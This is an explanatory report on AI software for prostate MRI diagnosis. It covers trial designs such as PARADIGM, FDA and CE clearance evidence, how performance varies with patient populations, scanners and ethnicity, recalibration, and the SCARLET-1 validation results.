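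DeepHealth, owned by the American imaging provider RadNet, has also studied using its software for uncertain scans. Imaging Technology News' *MRI Study Shows AI Could Help Avoid Prostate Biopsies* (2026) carries the company's announcement of a paper published in *European Radiology*. The retrospective study covered 787 men, 380 of whom had significant cancer. They were scanned in Germany, the Netherlands and the United States between 2014 and 2025, on scanners from five manufacturers. Combining the radiologists' assessments with the software could have reduced biopsies by 18.9% with a sensitivity of 98.4%, missing about six of the 380 cancers.

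The benefit depends on which biopsies the 18.9% refers to. The announcement applies it to biopsies in general, whereas Diagnostic Imaging's *Can AI Improve Clarity for PI-RADS 3 Assessments on Prostate MRI?* (2026) describes a reduction in unnecessary biopsies. If all 787 men would otherwise have had a biopsy, 18.9% of the total is about 149 men, but 18.9% of the unnecessary biopsies is about 77. The benefit also depends on how many of the six missed cancers the radiologists would have found without the software. The study was retrospective, so no man skipped a biopsy because of the software.

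### PARADIGM

University College London is leading a larger prospective study, which it announced in June 2026. In PARADIGM (Prostate MRI Analysis by Radiologists and AI – Disease Identification and Guided Management), 500 men with suspected prostate cancer and no earlier biopsy will each have their scan read by software and by a radiologist. The study will test whether the software is non-inferior to radiologists at detecting significant cancer.

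The trial's primary program is Lucida Medical's Pi, according to a copy of the registry entry published by Syfrah (2026). Men can take part if their PSA level is 20 or lower. The study excludes men who have already had a prostate MRI that affected their care, and men with metalwork, such as a hip replacement, that would distort the images.

*PARADIGM*, a summary from the UK's Health Research Authority, describes a process in which the software reports on the scan first. A radiologist then reads the scan without seeing that report, and a second program may also read it. Finally, the radiologist sees the software's findings and writes a merged report. Urologists will take targeted cores from suspicious lesions that either the radiologist or the software found.

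Ng, Asif and colleagues add in *AI or Radiologist Interpretation for Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* that the radiologist can overrule the software for safety. If this leads a urologist to skip a spot that only the software marked, the software cannot get credit for any cancer there. The comparison will be fairest if radiologists seldom overrule the software.

The primary outcome is the share of men in whom significant cancer is found. Reading each man's scan both ways makes the comparison much more precise than dividing the men into two groups. Suppose 200 of the 500 men have significant cancer that shows up on biopsy. The radiologist and the software both find 180 of these cancers, the radiologist alone finds 12 and the software alone finds 8. If b is the number found only by the radiologist, c the number found only by the software and n the number of men, the difference and its standard error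 are

difference = (c − b) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The difference is −0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.9. The 180 cancers that both found do not add to the uncertainty. If a radiologist instead read the scans of 250 men and the software read those of another 250, the standard error would be about 4.3 points, because one group might contain more cancers. That design would need nearly 12,000 men to match the paired study's precision.

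The non-inferiority margin needs careful reading because the primary outcome is a percentage of all the men, including those without cancer. In this example, a shortfall of 5 percentage points would mean missing 25 of the 200 cancers, or one in eight.

Software could also do well on the primary outcome by flagging almost everyone. The secondary outcomes guard against this because they include the numbers of group 1 cancers, scans that look clear and scans with an indeterminate score. They are especially important for Pi because it flagged 77% of the men without significant cancer at one hospital in *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*. The researchers will also study cost-effectiveness.

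PARADIGM should provide much better evidence on stand-alone performance than on assisted reading. The merged reports could show how often radiologists change their minds in practice, but the radiologists will write them after forming their own opinions. In two earlier experiments with that order of reading, radiologists rarely changed their scores. The registry entry lists agreement between the software and the radiologist as an outcome, but testing whether software makes radiologists more consistent with one another would require at least two radiologists to read each scan.

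A man whose scan looks clear to both the radiologist and the software will usually have no biopsy if his risk is otherwise low. According to Syfrah's registry copy, this is expected to apply to about 30% of the men. Cancers that both miss in these men will not be counted, which will make both seem more sensitive than they are but should not favour either one.

Ng and colleagues report that 81 centres in 25 countries have expressed interest in taking part. The researchers planned to recruit for 18 months from October 2026, and the registry entry gives January 2029 as the expected completion date. The funders include Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research, the EAU's research foundation and the John Black Charitable Foundation. Chief investigator Veeru Kasivisvanathan says in MedImaging International's *International Study Assesses AI for Prostate Cancer MRI Interpretation*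 (2026) that the study is "not about replacing radiologists" but about how AI might fit safely into care.

### Why a randomised trial would be difficult

Neither the Seoul study nor PARADIGM randomises men to a reading with or without software. Ng and colleagues expect PARADIGM to provide the first highest-grade prospective evidence of how accurately AI detects significant cancer on prostate MRI. If they are right, no completed randomised trial has yet provided such evidence.

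Such a trial would have to be very large if the benefit is as small as Twilt and colleagues found. In their experiment, the share of all men whose cancer a radiologist flagged rose only from about 32.0% to 32.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two equal groups, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs approximately

n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / d²

men in each group, where p is the average rate in the two groups. For this small difference, n is about 48,000. Detecting the reduction in false alarms would take fewer men, about 7,000 in each group, because the difference was larger (from 35.2% of all men to 33.0%).

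A paired study does not need this many men, but it cannot replace a randomised trial for every purpose. In PARADIGM, every man benefits from both readings, so later infections or missed cancers cannot be attributed to either one. A randomised trial could follow two groups of men for several years and compare their outcomes. It could also measure effects on a department, such as reading time, probably with far fewer men.

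### What clearance in the United States requires

Companies can sell this software in the United States without evidence from a randomised trial or even a prospective study. They usually apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for 510(k) clearance, which requires the agency to find the product "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. This process is less demanding than the premarket approval required for higher-risk devices.

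Programs that both mark lesions and rate their level of suspicion belong to a category called radiological computer-assisted detection and diagnosis software. The regulation for this category requires tests of the software alone and evidence that readers detect and diagnose disease better with it. Companies can gather the evidence on readers from stored scans in a multireader multicase study.

The FDA cleared Siemens's Prostate MR AI in March 2025 (FDA, 2025) and DeepHealth ProstateAI in April 2026 (FDA, 2026). The consultancy Innolitics publishes the evidence behind these decisions in *Prostate MR AI (VA10A)* and *DeepHealth ProstateAI*, and does the same for a program from the Spanish company Quibim in *QP-Prostate® CAD*.

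| Program | Readers, scans | What counted as cancer | Readers' AUC without and with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate MR AI | 12, 340 | Grade group 1 or higher | 0.676 to 0.701 |
| DeepHealth ProstateAI | 12, 250 | Grade group 1 or higher, correctly located | 0.614 to 0.705 |
| QP-Prostate CAD | 9, 228 | Grade group 2 or higher | 0.849 to 0.868 |

The DeepHealth figures come from *Impact of an integrated AI platform on prostate MRI interpretation*, which had 12 readers and 250 scans, matching the company's description of its clearance study. The AUCs of the three programs are not comparable. Group 1 cancers are often hard to see on MRI, so readers will look less accurate if a study counts them, and even less accurate if readers must also mark each cancer's location. Some of the gain for Prostate MR AI and DeepHealth ProstateAI could also come from higher scores for harmless tumours.

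The gain needed for clearance can be small. Innolitics reports that the AUC rose by 0.019 with QP-Prostate CAD (confidence interval 0.001 to 0.038), or about 19 more correctly ranked pairs of men in every 1,000. The gain is statistically significant, but its true size could be close to zero.

The 228 men in Quibim (2025) had an average age of 65, and exactly half had significant cancer. Siemens scanners produced 62% of the scans, and 86% of the scans were done at 3 tesla, the stronger of the two common field strengths. The study therefore provides less evidence about how the program will perform at hospitals with older scanners or a smaller share of patients with cancer.

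The reference standard can also be weak. Innolitics describes a study of another program, ProstatID, in which 20 of the 150 men had a negative MRI and incomplete follow-up. Some of the evidence that these 20 men had no cancer therefore came from the same kind of scan that the study's readers had to interpret.

Some prostate MRI products can receive FDA clearance without a reader study. In September 2025, the FDA cleared an updated version of Siemens's AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR, which it classes as image management and processing software rather than detection software. Innolitics reports that the application relied on software testing and equivalence to an earlier product, without new clinical results. FDA clearance alone therefore does not mean that a product has been shown to make radiologists more accurate.

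### Agreement in the clearance studies

Two of these clearance studies measured consistency as well as accuracy. With Prostate MR AI, kappa among the 12 readers rose from 0.283 to 0.371, a statistically significant increase, though agreement was still only "fair" on the usual scale. The readers' AUC rose by only 0.025, or by 0.037 in a more restrictive analysis. The study had more readers than most other experiments on agreement.

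DeepHealth used the Dice coefficient to measure how closely readers' outlines of lesions matched. The coefficient is twice the volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes. It ranges from 0 for outlines that do not overlap to 1 for identical outlines. Two 100-voxel outlines that share 50 voxels have a coefficient of 0.5.

| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
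| Median overlap between readers | 0.465 | 1.0 |
| Median overlap with the reference outline | 0.508 | 0.549 |

A median agreement of 1.0 between readers means that at least half of the comparisons were between practically identical outlines. Twelve people drawing by hand would not achieve that, so they must often have accepted the software's outline unchanged. The company accurately describes the gain in consistency as a 65% reduction in reader variability, but the outlines matched the true extent of the cancer only slightly better than before. A urologist aiming a needle would get nearly the same outline from any of these radiologists, and those outlines could share the same errors.

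The readers detected 48% of cancerous lesions without the software and 61% with it, a relative increase of 27%. In a press release about its regulatory approvals, DeepHealth attributes a 27% increase to "real-world deployment". The matching figure from the experiment comes from radiologists reading stored scans in a controlled study, which is weaker evidence of what happens in routine care.

### The CE mark and clinical guidelines

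To sell diagnostic software in the European Union, a company needs to put a CE mark on it, declaring that it meets the EU's requirements for medical devices. An independent organisation called a notified body normally has to check the company's quality controls and technical documents first. The company must also supply a clinical evaluation showing that the software is safe and performs as intended. The evaluation can draw on published research, existing data and new studies, and does not have to include a randomised trial.

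A CE mark gives little indication of how much a product will help a radiologist. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* reports that research on CE-marked prostate software has mostly examined feasibility or stand-alone performance. In its own experiment, a CE-marked Siemens program did not significantly improve accuracy. According to Imaging Technology News, DeepHealth announced in May 2026 that Prostate AI had received a CE mark and FDA clearance.

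Guideline bodies are more cautious than regulators, partly because regulators decide whether a company may sell a product, while guideline bodies advise doctors whether to use it. The EAU, for example, still wants more research on how radiologists and software work together. In the United States, Kardjadj keeps AI separate from the established steps in diagnosing prostate cancer. In his review, he advises judging each tool by its intended use, validation quality and regulatory status, and by whether it works reliably across hospitals and improves diagnostic decisions.

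## What happens when patients differ from those in the training data

Detection software is trained on one set of patients and may be less accurate for patients who differ from them. The first PI-CAI system, which outperformed 62 radiologists, was trained on scans of men at three Dutch centres. According to Saha and colleagues, all the scans in PI-CAI, including the Norwegian test scans, came from nine types of scanner made by Siemens or Philips. The hospitals had not recorded the men's ethnicity, so nobody can check how many Black or Asian men the training data included.

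For the system's retrained successor, the researchers collected another 10,264 scans from 22 cities in 13 countries, including Hanoi, Nairobi and San Francisco. The scans came from 34 types of scanner made by six manufacturers. But the researchers had ethnicity data for only 2,435 of these scans, all from two American hospitals. That is about 12% of the two collections combined.

Hospitals usually know less about the software they can buy. Langkilde, Gren and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of AI for prostate cancer detection in biparametric-MRI screening population data*, note that companies disclose little about their training data. Published research has similar gaps. *A Narrative Review of Artificial Intelligence in MRI-Guided Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* reports that most studies describe their models in detail, but fewer describe the patients' demographic and clinical characteristics.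 *Transparency and Representation in Clinical Research Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Oncology*, a review that covers all cancers, found that few studies reported race, and the ones that did included too few patients who were not White.

Unequal access to MRI makes this harder to fix. Applied Radiology's *Study Highlights Racial Disparities in Prostate Cancer Imaging Utilization* (2025) describes a meta-analysis in which White men were three times as likely as Black men to have a prostate MRI. A developer who collected every scan at a typical hospital would still have too few from Black men.

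Researchers also seldom test their models at new hospitals. *A systematic review of the diagnostic accuracy of deep learning models* found that only a third of 25 studies did so. *Real-world assessment of a deep learning neural network algorithm* (Shea, Wesolowski and colleagues, 2026) found none among more than 30 studies, probably because it used a stricter definition of external data. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* tested Pi on later patients at several hospitals, but those hospitals had supplied scans for its development, so the results do not show how Pi would perform at a new one.

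### The same result in three groups of men

Some of the difficulty with a new population arises because the proportion of men with significant cancer is different. Suppose a program has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60% at every hospital. The table applies those figures to 1,000 men from each of three groups. About 10% of men had significant cancer in a Swedish screening trial, 34% in the test set of Twilt and colleagues, and 86.5% in a group at a Norwegian referral hospital.

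| Share with significant cancer | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | Other men flagged | Other men cleared | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 10 | 360 | 540 | 20% | 98% |
| 34% | 306 | 34 | 264 | 396 | 54% | 92% |
| 86.5% | 778 | 87 | 54 | 81 | 94% | 48% |

In the screening group, four out of five men the program flags have no significant cancer. In the referral group, slightly more than half of the men it clears do have significant cancer.

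The actual results from the Norwegian hospital were even worse for men with a clear scan. *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* tested mdprostate, a program from the German company Mediaire, on 959 men who had all had a biopsy. At a threshold of 3, the software and the radiologists' routine reports compared as follows:

| | Significant cancers missed, of 830 | Other men flagged, of 129 | Negative predictive value (95% interval) |
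|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 33 | 102 | 45% (32% to 58%) |
| Software | 72 | 81 | 40% (31% to 49%) |

The software cleared 120 men, of whom 72 had significant cancer, and 24 of those cancers were in grade groups 3 to 5. The radiologists cleared 60 men, of whom seven had cancer in those grade groups. The AUCs were close (0.74 for the software and 0.76 for the radiologists), but a hospital that used this software to rule out biopsies would have missed more than twice as many cancers as one that relied on the radiologists.

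It is harder to attribute the misses to differences between these men and the patients in the training data. The radiologists' specificity was only 21%, partly because doctors had already chosen these men for biopsy, so the group was difficult for everyone. A test on one group cannot show how much better the software would have done on another.

Agreement between radiologists also depends on the mix of patients. Saha and colleagues calculated from the readings of the 62 PI-CAI radiologists that, at a threshold of 3, two radiologists agreed on 88.7% of men with significant cancer and 65.8% of men without it. At those rates, they would agree on about 74% of men in a group where 34% have significant cancer, and about 68% in a group where 10% do. The actual drop in agreement could be smaller, because healthy men in a screening programme may be easier to agree on than healthy men in a clinic.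 Still, a hospital should not attribute a change in agreement to software if its patients changed at the same time.

### Measured problems in screening

The calculation above keeps sensitivity and specificity fixed, but these can also change. Men in screening programmes are usually younger than men in a clinic and have smaller, denser prostates, and most have no symptoms. In *A pilot study of AI-assisted reading of prostate MRI*, Thimansson, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) ran a Siemens program on scans from 57 men in a testing programme in southern Sweden, who had a median age of 56 and a median PSA of 3.6. The program's developers had not trained it on a screening population.

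| | Men scored 4 or 5, of 57 | Known significant cancers among them, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Local radiologists | 13 | 5 |
| Two experts in consensus | 8 | 5 |
| Software | 29 | 7 |

The software and the experts may have agreed hardly more than they would by chance (weighted kappa 0.17, confidence interval −0.01 to 0.35). The local radiologists agreed with the experts more closely, with a kappa of 0.55.

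The software flagged two more of the known cancers than the experts did, so the low kappa doesn't prove that it was less accurate. But it also flagged many other men. Of its 29 positives, 17 never had a biopsy, because the local radiologists had seen no reason for one, and the experts gave none of these men a 4 or 5. Thimansson and colleagues think it highly unlikely that most of them had significant cancer, which is rare at that age. If the programme had applied its rules, which also use PSA density, to the software's scores, it would have sent 31 men for biopsy instead of 21.

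This was a small pilot, and its result may not apply to every program or screening group. Thimansson and colleagues cite an earlier test by Winkel and colleagues on 48 screened men, in which agreement between software and experts had a kappa of 0.42.

Thimansson and colleagues recommend training software on scans from screening programmes. Langkilde and colleagues tried this with 1,354 scans from a screening trial in Gothenburg, using 1,086 to train a standard network and 268 to test it. All the scans came from one scanner and followed one protocol, which should have made the task easier.

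The network had an AUC of 0.83 (confidence interval 0.73 to 0.92). At a threshold where it found 27 of the 29 significant cancers, the same number as the radiologists, it wrongly flagged 114 of the other 239 men, compared with about 57 for the radiologists. The radiologists had given 81 of those 114 men a score of 1 or 2. Typical false alarms included a vein beside the prostate, a well-defined nodule in the transition zone and an image distortion caused by gas in the rectum. All three can look bright on diffusion images, but a radiologist can often dismiss them based on their position.

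Training on the same kind of patient was therefore not enough. Only 119 of the training scans showed significant cancer, because cancer is uncommon in screening, and a network may need many more examples. The comparison also somewhat favoured the radiologists, because 15 of the 148 scans counted as showing significant cancer in the whole dataset had no biopsy proof and relied on a radiologist's second look.

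### Men under active surveillance

Under active surveillance, doctors monitor a known cancer with PSA tests, scans and repeat biopsies instead of treating it immediately. *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance* (Hall, 2026) describes a test of a newer version of the Siemens program on 600 men, presented at the 2026 RSNA meeting.

| Group | Men | AUC |
|---|---|---|
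| No earlier biopsy | 358 | 0.832 |
| Earlier negative biopsy | 119 | 0.822 |
| Active surveillance | 123 | 0.707 |

An earlier negative biopsy made almost no difference. The drop for men under surveillance was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. If about half the men in each group had significant cancer, the gap between men under surveillance and men with no earlier biopsy could be from about 2 to 23 points. At a threshold of 3, the software's specificity for men under surveillance was 32%, so it flagged about two-thirds of those without significant cancer.

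A likely reason is that most men under surveillance have a tumour of some kind, so the software has to tell harmless tumours from dangerous ones. Suppose a program's AUC is 0.90 for telling men with significant cancer from men with no cancer, and 0.70 for telling them from men with group 1 cancer. The overall AUC is the average of the two, weighted by each group's share of the men without significant cancer. If 20% of those men have group 1 cancer, the AUC is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.86. If 90% do, the same program's AUC is 0.72.

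Radiologists face the same difficulty. Hall reports that they had better specificity than the software across the 600 men but does not give the radiologists' AUC for each group, so the software may have lost no more accuracy than a radiologist would.

### Scanners, image quality and labels

Researchers have less direct evidence about scanners, but there is good reason to expect problems, because the same tumour can look different under another protocol. With the tissue values used earlier (an ADC of 0.0008 for the suspicious tissue and 0.0015 for the other), the suspicious tissue is about twice as bright as the other at a b-value of 1,000 and four times as bright at 2,000. A network trained on images from only one of these settings could misjudge images from the other. To avoid this, the Siemens program in the Swedish pilot calculated an image at a b-value of 2,000 from whatever diffusion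 images it received.

Magnet strength made no clear difference in the Norwegian study. The AUC of mdprostate was 0.78 on the 176 scans from 1.5 tesla machines and 0.73 on the 783 from 3 tesla machines, a gap that chance could easily explain. But the 1.5 tesla estimate was imprecise, with an interval from 0.69 to 0.88. The two groups of patients also differed, because the hospital reserved one of the 1.5 tesla machines mainly for men with metal implants.

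A better test is to scan the same men on different machines. *External Validation of a Previously Developed Deep Learning-based Prostate Lesion Detection Algorithm* used this design, with patients who had one scan at an outside hospital and another at the researchers' own. A different mix of patients cannot explain any difference in accuracy, but the reason for the second scan could, if doctors ordered it because the first was poor.

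Poor images probably make software less accurate, as well as people. AuntMinnie reports that in a study of nearly 12,500 scans from one centre, standardising image quality raised radiologists' accuracy for significant cancer from 77% to 85%. Studies of software often leave out the worst scans. The Norwegian researchers excluded scans of inadequate quality, and Langkilde and colleagues excluded 17 men whose hip replacements had ruined the diffusion images. The software's accuracy on such scans is therefore mostly unknown, and hospitals need a rule for withholding its output when the images are too poor.

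Software trained on labels from a hospital that seldom does a biopsy after a clear scan may also learn to miss the same kinds of cancer that the hospital misses, and repeat those errors elsewhere. Langkilde and colleagues guarded against this by following every man for at least three years and rereading doubtful scans. Without those checks, they would have labelled 34 of their 148 cancer scans as healthy. Nineteen of these were from men diagnosed with cancer only during follow-up, and the other 15 had no biopsy proof.

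Some developers do not use biopsy results as labels. Mediaire trained mdprostate on lesions with PI-RADS scores of 3 to 5, which an automated system had outlined under radiologists' supervision. A program trained this way learns what those radiologists would call suspicious, including the spots they tend to overrate. No study described here has measured how much accuracy such software loses when it is used at a hospital whose radiologists have different habits.

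### What is known about ethnicity

There is very little direct evidence on whether detection software is less accurate for some ethnic groups. Most of the relevant studies tested radiologists rather than software. *Assessing the accuracy of multiparametric MRI to predict clinically significant prostate cancer* compared 108 Black, 108 White and 64 Hispanic men at a threshold of 3. The counts in the table were derived from the published percentages, and the 95% intervals were calculated from those counts.

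| | Significant cancers flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 55 of 57 | 96.5% (88% to 99%) | 21.6% (12% to 35%) |
| White men | 45 of 46 | 97.8% (89% to 100%) | 27.4% (18% to 40%) |
| Hispanic men | 21 of 24 | 87.5% (69% to 96%) | 17.5% (9% to 32%) |

Sensitivity was almost the same for Black and White men, but the true figure for Black men could be anywhere from about 10 points lower to 8 points higher. The paper reports significantly lower sensitivity for Hispanic men than for White men (p = 0.01), but that result depends on three missed cancers, and an exact test on these counts gives a p of about 0.11.

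Larger studies can also be imprecise. *Negative Predictive Value of a Prostate MRI in Black Men* combined two groups of patients, 1,251 in all, of whom roughly 290 were Black. Its researchers calculated that they could detect a 5-point difference in negative predictive value. But that measure includes only men with negative scans, and there were about 185 of them. If around 63 of these men were Black, as the make-up of the two groups suggests, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more.

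There is better evidence that the same score can mean a different risk in different groups of patients. Driscoll, Handa and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating PI-RADS lesions and clinically significant prostate cancer*, analysed 665 men from an American biopsy trial who had a score of 3 to 5, including 88 Black men and 36 Asian men. A summary, *Evaluating PI-RADS Lesions in Black and Asian versus White Men* (2026), reports that Black men had significantly higher rates of clinically significant cancer than White men, particularly with a score of 3 or 4. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were so few Black men at each score. For example, if 12 of 30 men with a given score had significant cancer, the rate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from 25% to 58%.

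If cancer is more common in a group, the same score means a higher risk, as in the table of three groups. This can happen even when the images look no different. Software that copies PI-RADS would then also understate the risk for Black men, even if it found their cancers as well as it found other men's.

Cancers might also be harder to find in some men. *Racial Disparities in Quantitative MRI for African American and White Men* matched 37 African American men with 74 White men by age, PSA level and prostate volume. In the transition zone, radiologists detected 67.3% of significant cancers in the African American men and 80.3% in the White men (p = 0.026). In the peripheral zone, the figures were 81.2% and 76.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The study included few African American men, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

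*An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation of prostate MRI* did examine race, but for a different task. It tested how the racial balance of the training data affects networks that outline the prostate. Its first experiment used scans from a single London site and one type of scanner, so scanner differences cannot explain the results. A bad outline could distort the measured prostate volume, and therefore the PSA density and the advice about a biopsy. But a network that outlines the gland equally well in all men could still miss more cancers in some of them.

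Findings from other kinds of medical imaging are somewhat concerning. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a review of 27 studies, found that medical AI was less sensitive for minority patients in some settings. In *A Call for the Inclusion and Reporting of Race and Ethnicity Demographics*, Baca, Chung and colleagues (2024) urged researchers who develop prostate MRI software to report their patients' race and ethnicity. Saha and colleagues planned to test the retrained system separately in White, Asian, Black and mixed or multiple ethnic groups. The software may plausibly be less accurate in Black men, but nobody has properly measured this yet.

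### How a shared program could fail one group consistently

Suppose 1,000 men have significant cancer, and 100 of them belong to a group that was rare in a program's training data. Without the program, each radiologist finds 85% of the cancers in that group and 85% in the other 900 men. Any two radiologists miss partly different cancers. For every 100 men with cancer, they disagree about 20 and both miss only five. The program finds 92% of the cancers in the 900 men and 80% in the 100. The table shows what happens if every radiologist copies the program's answers.

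| | Larger group, of 900 | Smaller group, of 100 | Overall sensitivity | Agreement on men with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 765 found | 85 found | 85% | 80% |
| Radiologists copying the program | 828 found | 80 found | 91% | 100% |

An ordinary reader study would report that the program improved both sensitivity and agreement. In the smaller group, though, each radiologist misses five more cancers with the program than without it. If every man gets a second opinion, the program leads to 15 more missed cancers, because two radiologists working independently would both have missed only five. A later scan may not help if the same program reads it and the tumour has hardly changed.

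The effect would usually be weaker than in this example because real radiologists do not copy software so completely. Those tested by Chen and colleagues rejected most of the software's advice when they disagreed with it. The effect would be strongest where readers accept the output without much checking, as they often seem to have done with the lesion outlines in DeepHealth's study. No experiment described here has shown this effect in an ethnic group, but a study that reports only overall accuracy and kappa could not detect it.

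### What recalibration and local testing can repair

Recalibration adjusts what a score means without changing how the program ranks the scans. It works well when only the cancer rate has changed. Odds are a probability divided by 1 minus that probability. If a share π₁ of the original patients had cancer and a share π₂ of the new ones do, the correction is

new odds = old odds × [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] / [π₁ / (1 − π₁)]

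If a program's score corresponds to a 50% chance of cancer in a group where 34% of men have it, the same score corresponds to an 18% chance in a group where 10% have it, and a 93% chance where 86.5% have it. This assumes that the scores of men with cancer are distributed the same way in all three groups, and that the same is true for men without cancer.

Even tools that work in several places may need such a correction elsewhere. HealthITAnalytics' *MRI-based prostate cancer risk calculators prone to underprediction* describes two calculators that combine MRI results with other information. They performed well in European and North American groups but tended to underestimate risk in a third group.

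A hospital can also change the threshold. Saha and colleagues advise each hospital to choose its own, based on its patients, what it will use the software for and how many biopsies it can do. However, changing the threshold only trades off false alarms against missed cancers. In the Swedish pilot, counting only the software's 5s as positive would have cut its positives from 29 to eight, the same number as the experts. But it would then have flagged only three of the 10 known cancers, while the experts flagged five. In the Gothenburg test, the network was less specific than the radiologists at all three sensitivities compared, so changing the threshold would not have closed the gap.

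A hospital can find out which problem it has by running the software on its own stored scans before using it on patients. A small test can reveal large faults. For example, 57 scans were enough to show that the Siemens program flagged far more men than the experts did. Measuring how often the software misses cancer takes many more scans. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 points either way, a hospital needs about 140 men with significant cancer, which takes roughly 410 scans if 34% of its patients have cancer, or 1,400 if 10% do. For the same precision in an ethnic group that makes up a tenth of its patients, it would need about ten times as many scans, which few hospitals have.

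Stored scans also reflect the hospital's own verification bias. Langkilde and colleagues reduced this problem by checking the Swedish Cancer Registry for later diagnoses. A hospital without such a registry may have to track its patients' later diagnoses itself.

Local test results can go out of date when the hospital replaces a scanner, the company updates the software or different men start coming for scans. Hall (2026) reports in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* that Saha and colleagues, who tested the retrained system on men from three trials, recommend continued monitoring because gradual changes in the mix of patients can affect performance before anyone notices.

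A hospital can most simply monitor the share of men the software flags, by scanner and, where recorded, by ethnicity. A sudden jump after an upgrade would show within a few hundred scans. The hospital can also track what share of flagged lesions turn out to be significant cancer. *Requirements for AI development and reporting for MRI prostate cancer detection* gives 40% to 70% as the expected range for lesions scored 4 or higher in men with no earlier biopsy. A figure of 25% would be a reason to investigate, though a fall in the cancer rate could also explain it. Neither measure detects cancers that both the software and the radiologist miss, which may take years to appear.

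If the software ranks one group's scans poorly, setting a lower threshold for that group would find more cancers but would also send more healthy men to biopsy. To improve the ranking itself, developers would have to retrain the software on more scans from that group, with reliable biopsy or follow-up results, and test it on scans from other men in the group.

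## The 22-country test of a retrained model

In October 2026, *Radiology* published SCARLET-1, a test of the retrained PI-CAI system on men from cities that had supplied none of its training scans. Saha and colleagues had set out their methods beforehand in a protocol. SCARLET-1 helps show how far a radiologist at a new hospital could trust the software's output. It cannot show whether the software makes radiologists more accurate or more consistent, because no radiologist saw the output during the test.

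### The model and the men

The retrained model, PI-CAI-2B, replaces the first system's five combined algorithms with an updated version of the best one. The researchers enlarged the part of the network that extracts information from the images. They trained the model on 18,371 scans of 17,178 men from 26 cities in 14 countries. About half of the scans came from the original PI-CAI training set. Hall (2026), in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI*, gives 18,471 training scans, which apparently includes 100 used for tuning.

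The count of 22 countries includes both training and testing. The outside test used scans from 20 cities in 12 countries. Four of those countries had also supplied training scans, but from other cities. The men came from three earlier trials.

| | PRIME | STHLM3-MRI | IP1-PROSTAGRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Diagnosis | Screening, with MRI after a blood test | Screening, with MRI as a first test |
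| Place | 18 cities in 11 countries | Stockholm | London area |
| Years of scans | 2023–2024 | 2018–2020 | 2018–2019 |
| Men analysed | 476 | 1,108 | 390 |
| Share with significant cancer, as assumed in the protocol | 30% | 17% | 4% |

The researchers excluded men already diagnosed with prostate cancer. The results therefore do not apply to men under active surveillance, the group in which the Siemens program did worst.

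Saha and colleagues also planned to measure the effect of the retraining by running the old and new models on the same 1,000 scans. These came from the 22 cities that had supplied the new training data, and the researchers expected the old model to do worse on the unfamiliar scanners. If the new model does better, the variety of its training data may be only part of the reason, because it also has a different design and has trained on other scans from the same hospitals.

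### Why the researchers did not simply measure accuracy

Most men with a negative scan never have a biopsy. In the cohorts as first planned, 33% of the men in PRIME, 67% in Stockholm and 59% in London had a negative scan with no biopsy or follow-up results to check it against.

Leaving these men out would have removed most of the healthy men from the screening cohorts. Counting them all as healthy would have caused verification bias, which Saha and colleagues expected would make the trials' own radiologists appear to have close to 100% sensitivity.

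They instead tested whether the software was "diagnostically interchangeable" with a radiologist. The software passes if it agrees with the standard-of-care diagnosis at least as often as a randomly chosen radiologist would, within a margin of 5 percentage points. Every man can be included, because every man has a standard-of-care diagnosis. He counts as positive if a pathologist found cancer of grade group 2 or higher. He counts as negative if the tissue showed no such cancer or, where nobody took tissue, if at least two expert radiologists agreed on a score of 1 or 2.

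### How the interchangeability test works

For this test, the researchers had to estimate how often a typical radiologist would match these diagnoses. No panel of radiologists read the 1,974 scans, so they used the answers of the 62 radiologists who had read 400 scans for PI-CAI. For each of those 400 scans, they calculated the share of readers whose answer matched the diagnosis. They then averaged the shares separately for men with and without significant cancer.

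| PI-CAI readers' threshold | Matched the diagnosis, men with cancer | Matched the diagnosis, men without |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.5% | 58.1% |
| 4 | 84.6% | 72.4% |

Cancer was more common in PI-CAI than in the new cohorts, so the researchers weighted the two averages by the share p of men with cancer in each cohort:

expected agreement = p × (agreement for men with cancer) + (1 − p) × (agreement for men without)

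For PRIME, with a threshold of 3, this is 0.30 × 89.5% + 0.70 × 58.1%, or 67.5%. For the screening cohorts, the researchers used a threshold of 4, as experts recommend for screening, and estimated 74.6% for Stockholm and 73.0% for London. The pass mark for each cohort is its estimate minus the margin of 5 points. The software passes if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its own agreement is above that mark.

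The protocol also estimates how often two radiologists would agree with each other, as background to the result. The calculation counts pairs of readers, as in the example of the nine Finnish radiologists. If n radiologists read a scan, they form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If A of those pairs gave the same answer, agreement on that scan is

P = A / [n(n − 1) / 2]

and the overall figure is the average of P across all scans. Weighted by cancer rate in the same way, the estimated agreement between two radiologists is 72.7% for PRIME, 76.0% for Stockholm and 74.3% for London. These figures play no part in the pass mark.

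### The results

The software passed in all three cohorts. Hall's article gives the AUCs and most of the agreement figures, but not agreement in Stockholm. That and the counts of men come from Yesil (2026), *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening*.

| | PRIME | Stockholm | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Software agreed with the diagnosis | 395 of 476 (83.0%) | 974 of 1,108 (87.9%) | 342 of 390 (87.7%) |
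| Estimate for an average radiologist | 67.5% | 74.6% | 73.0% |
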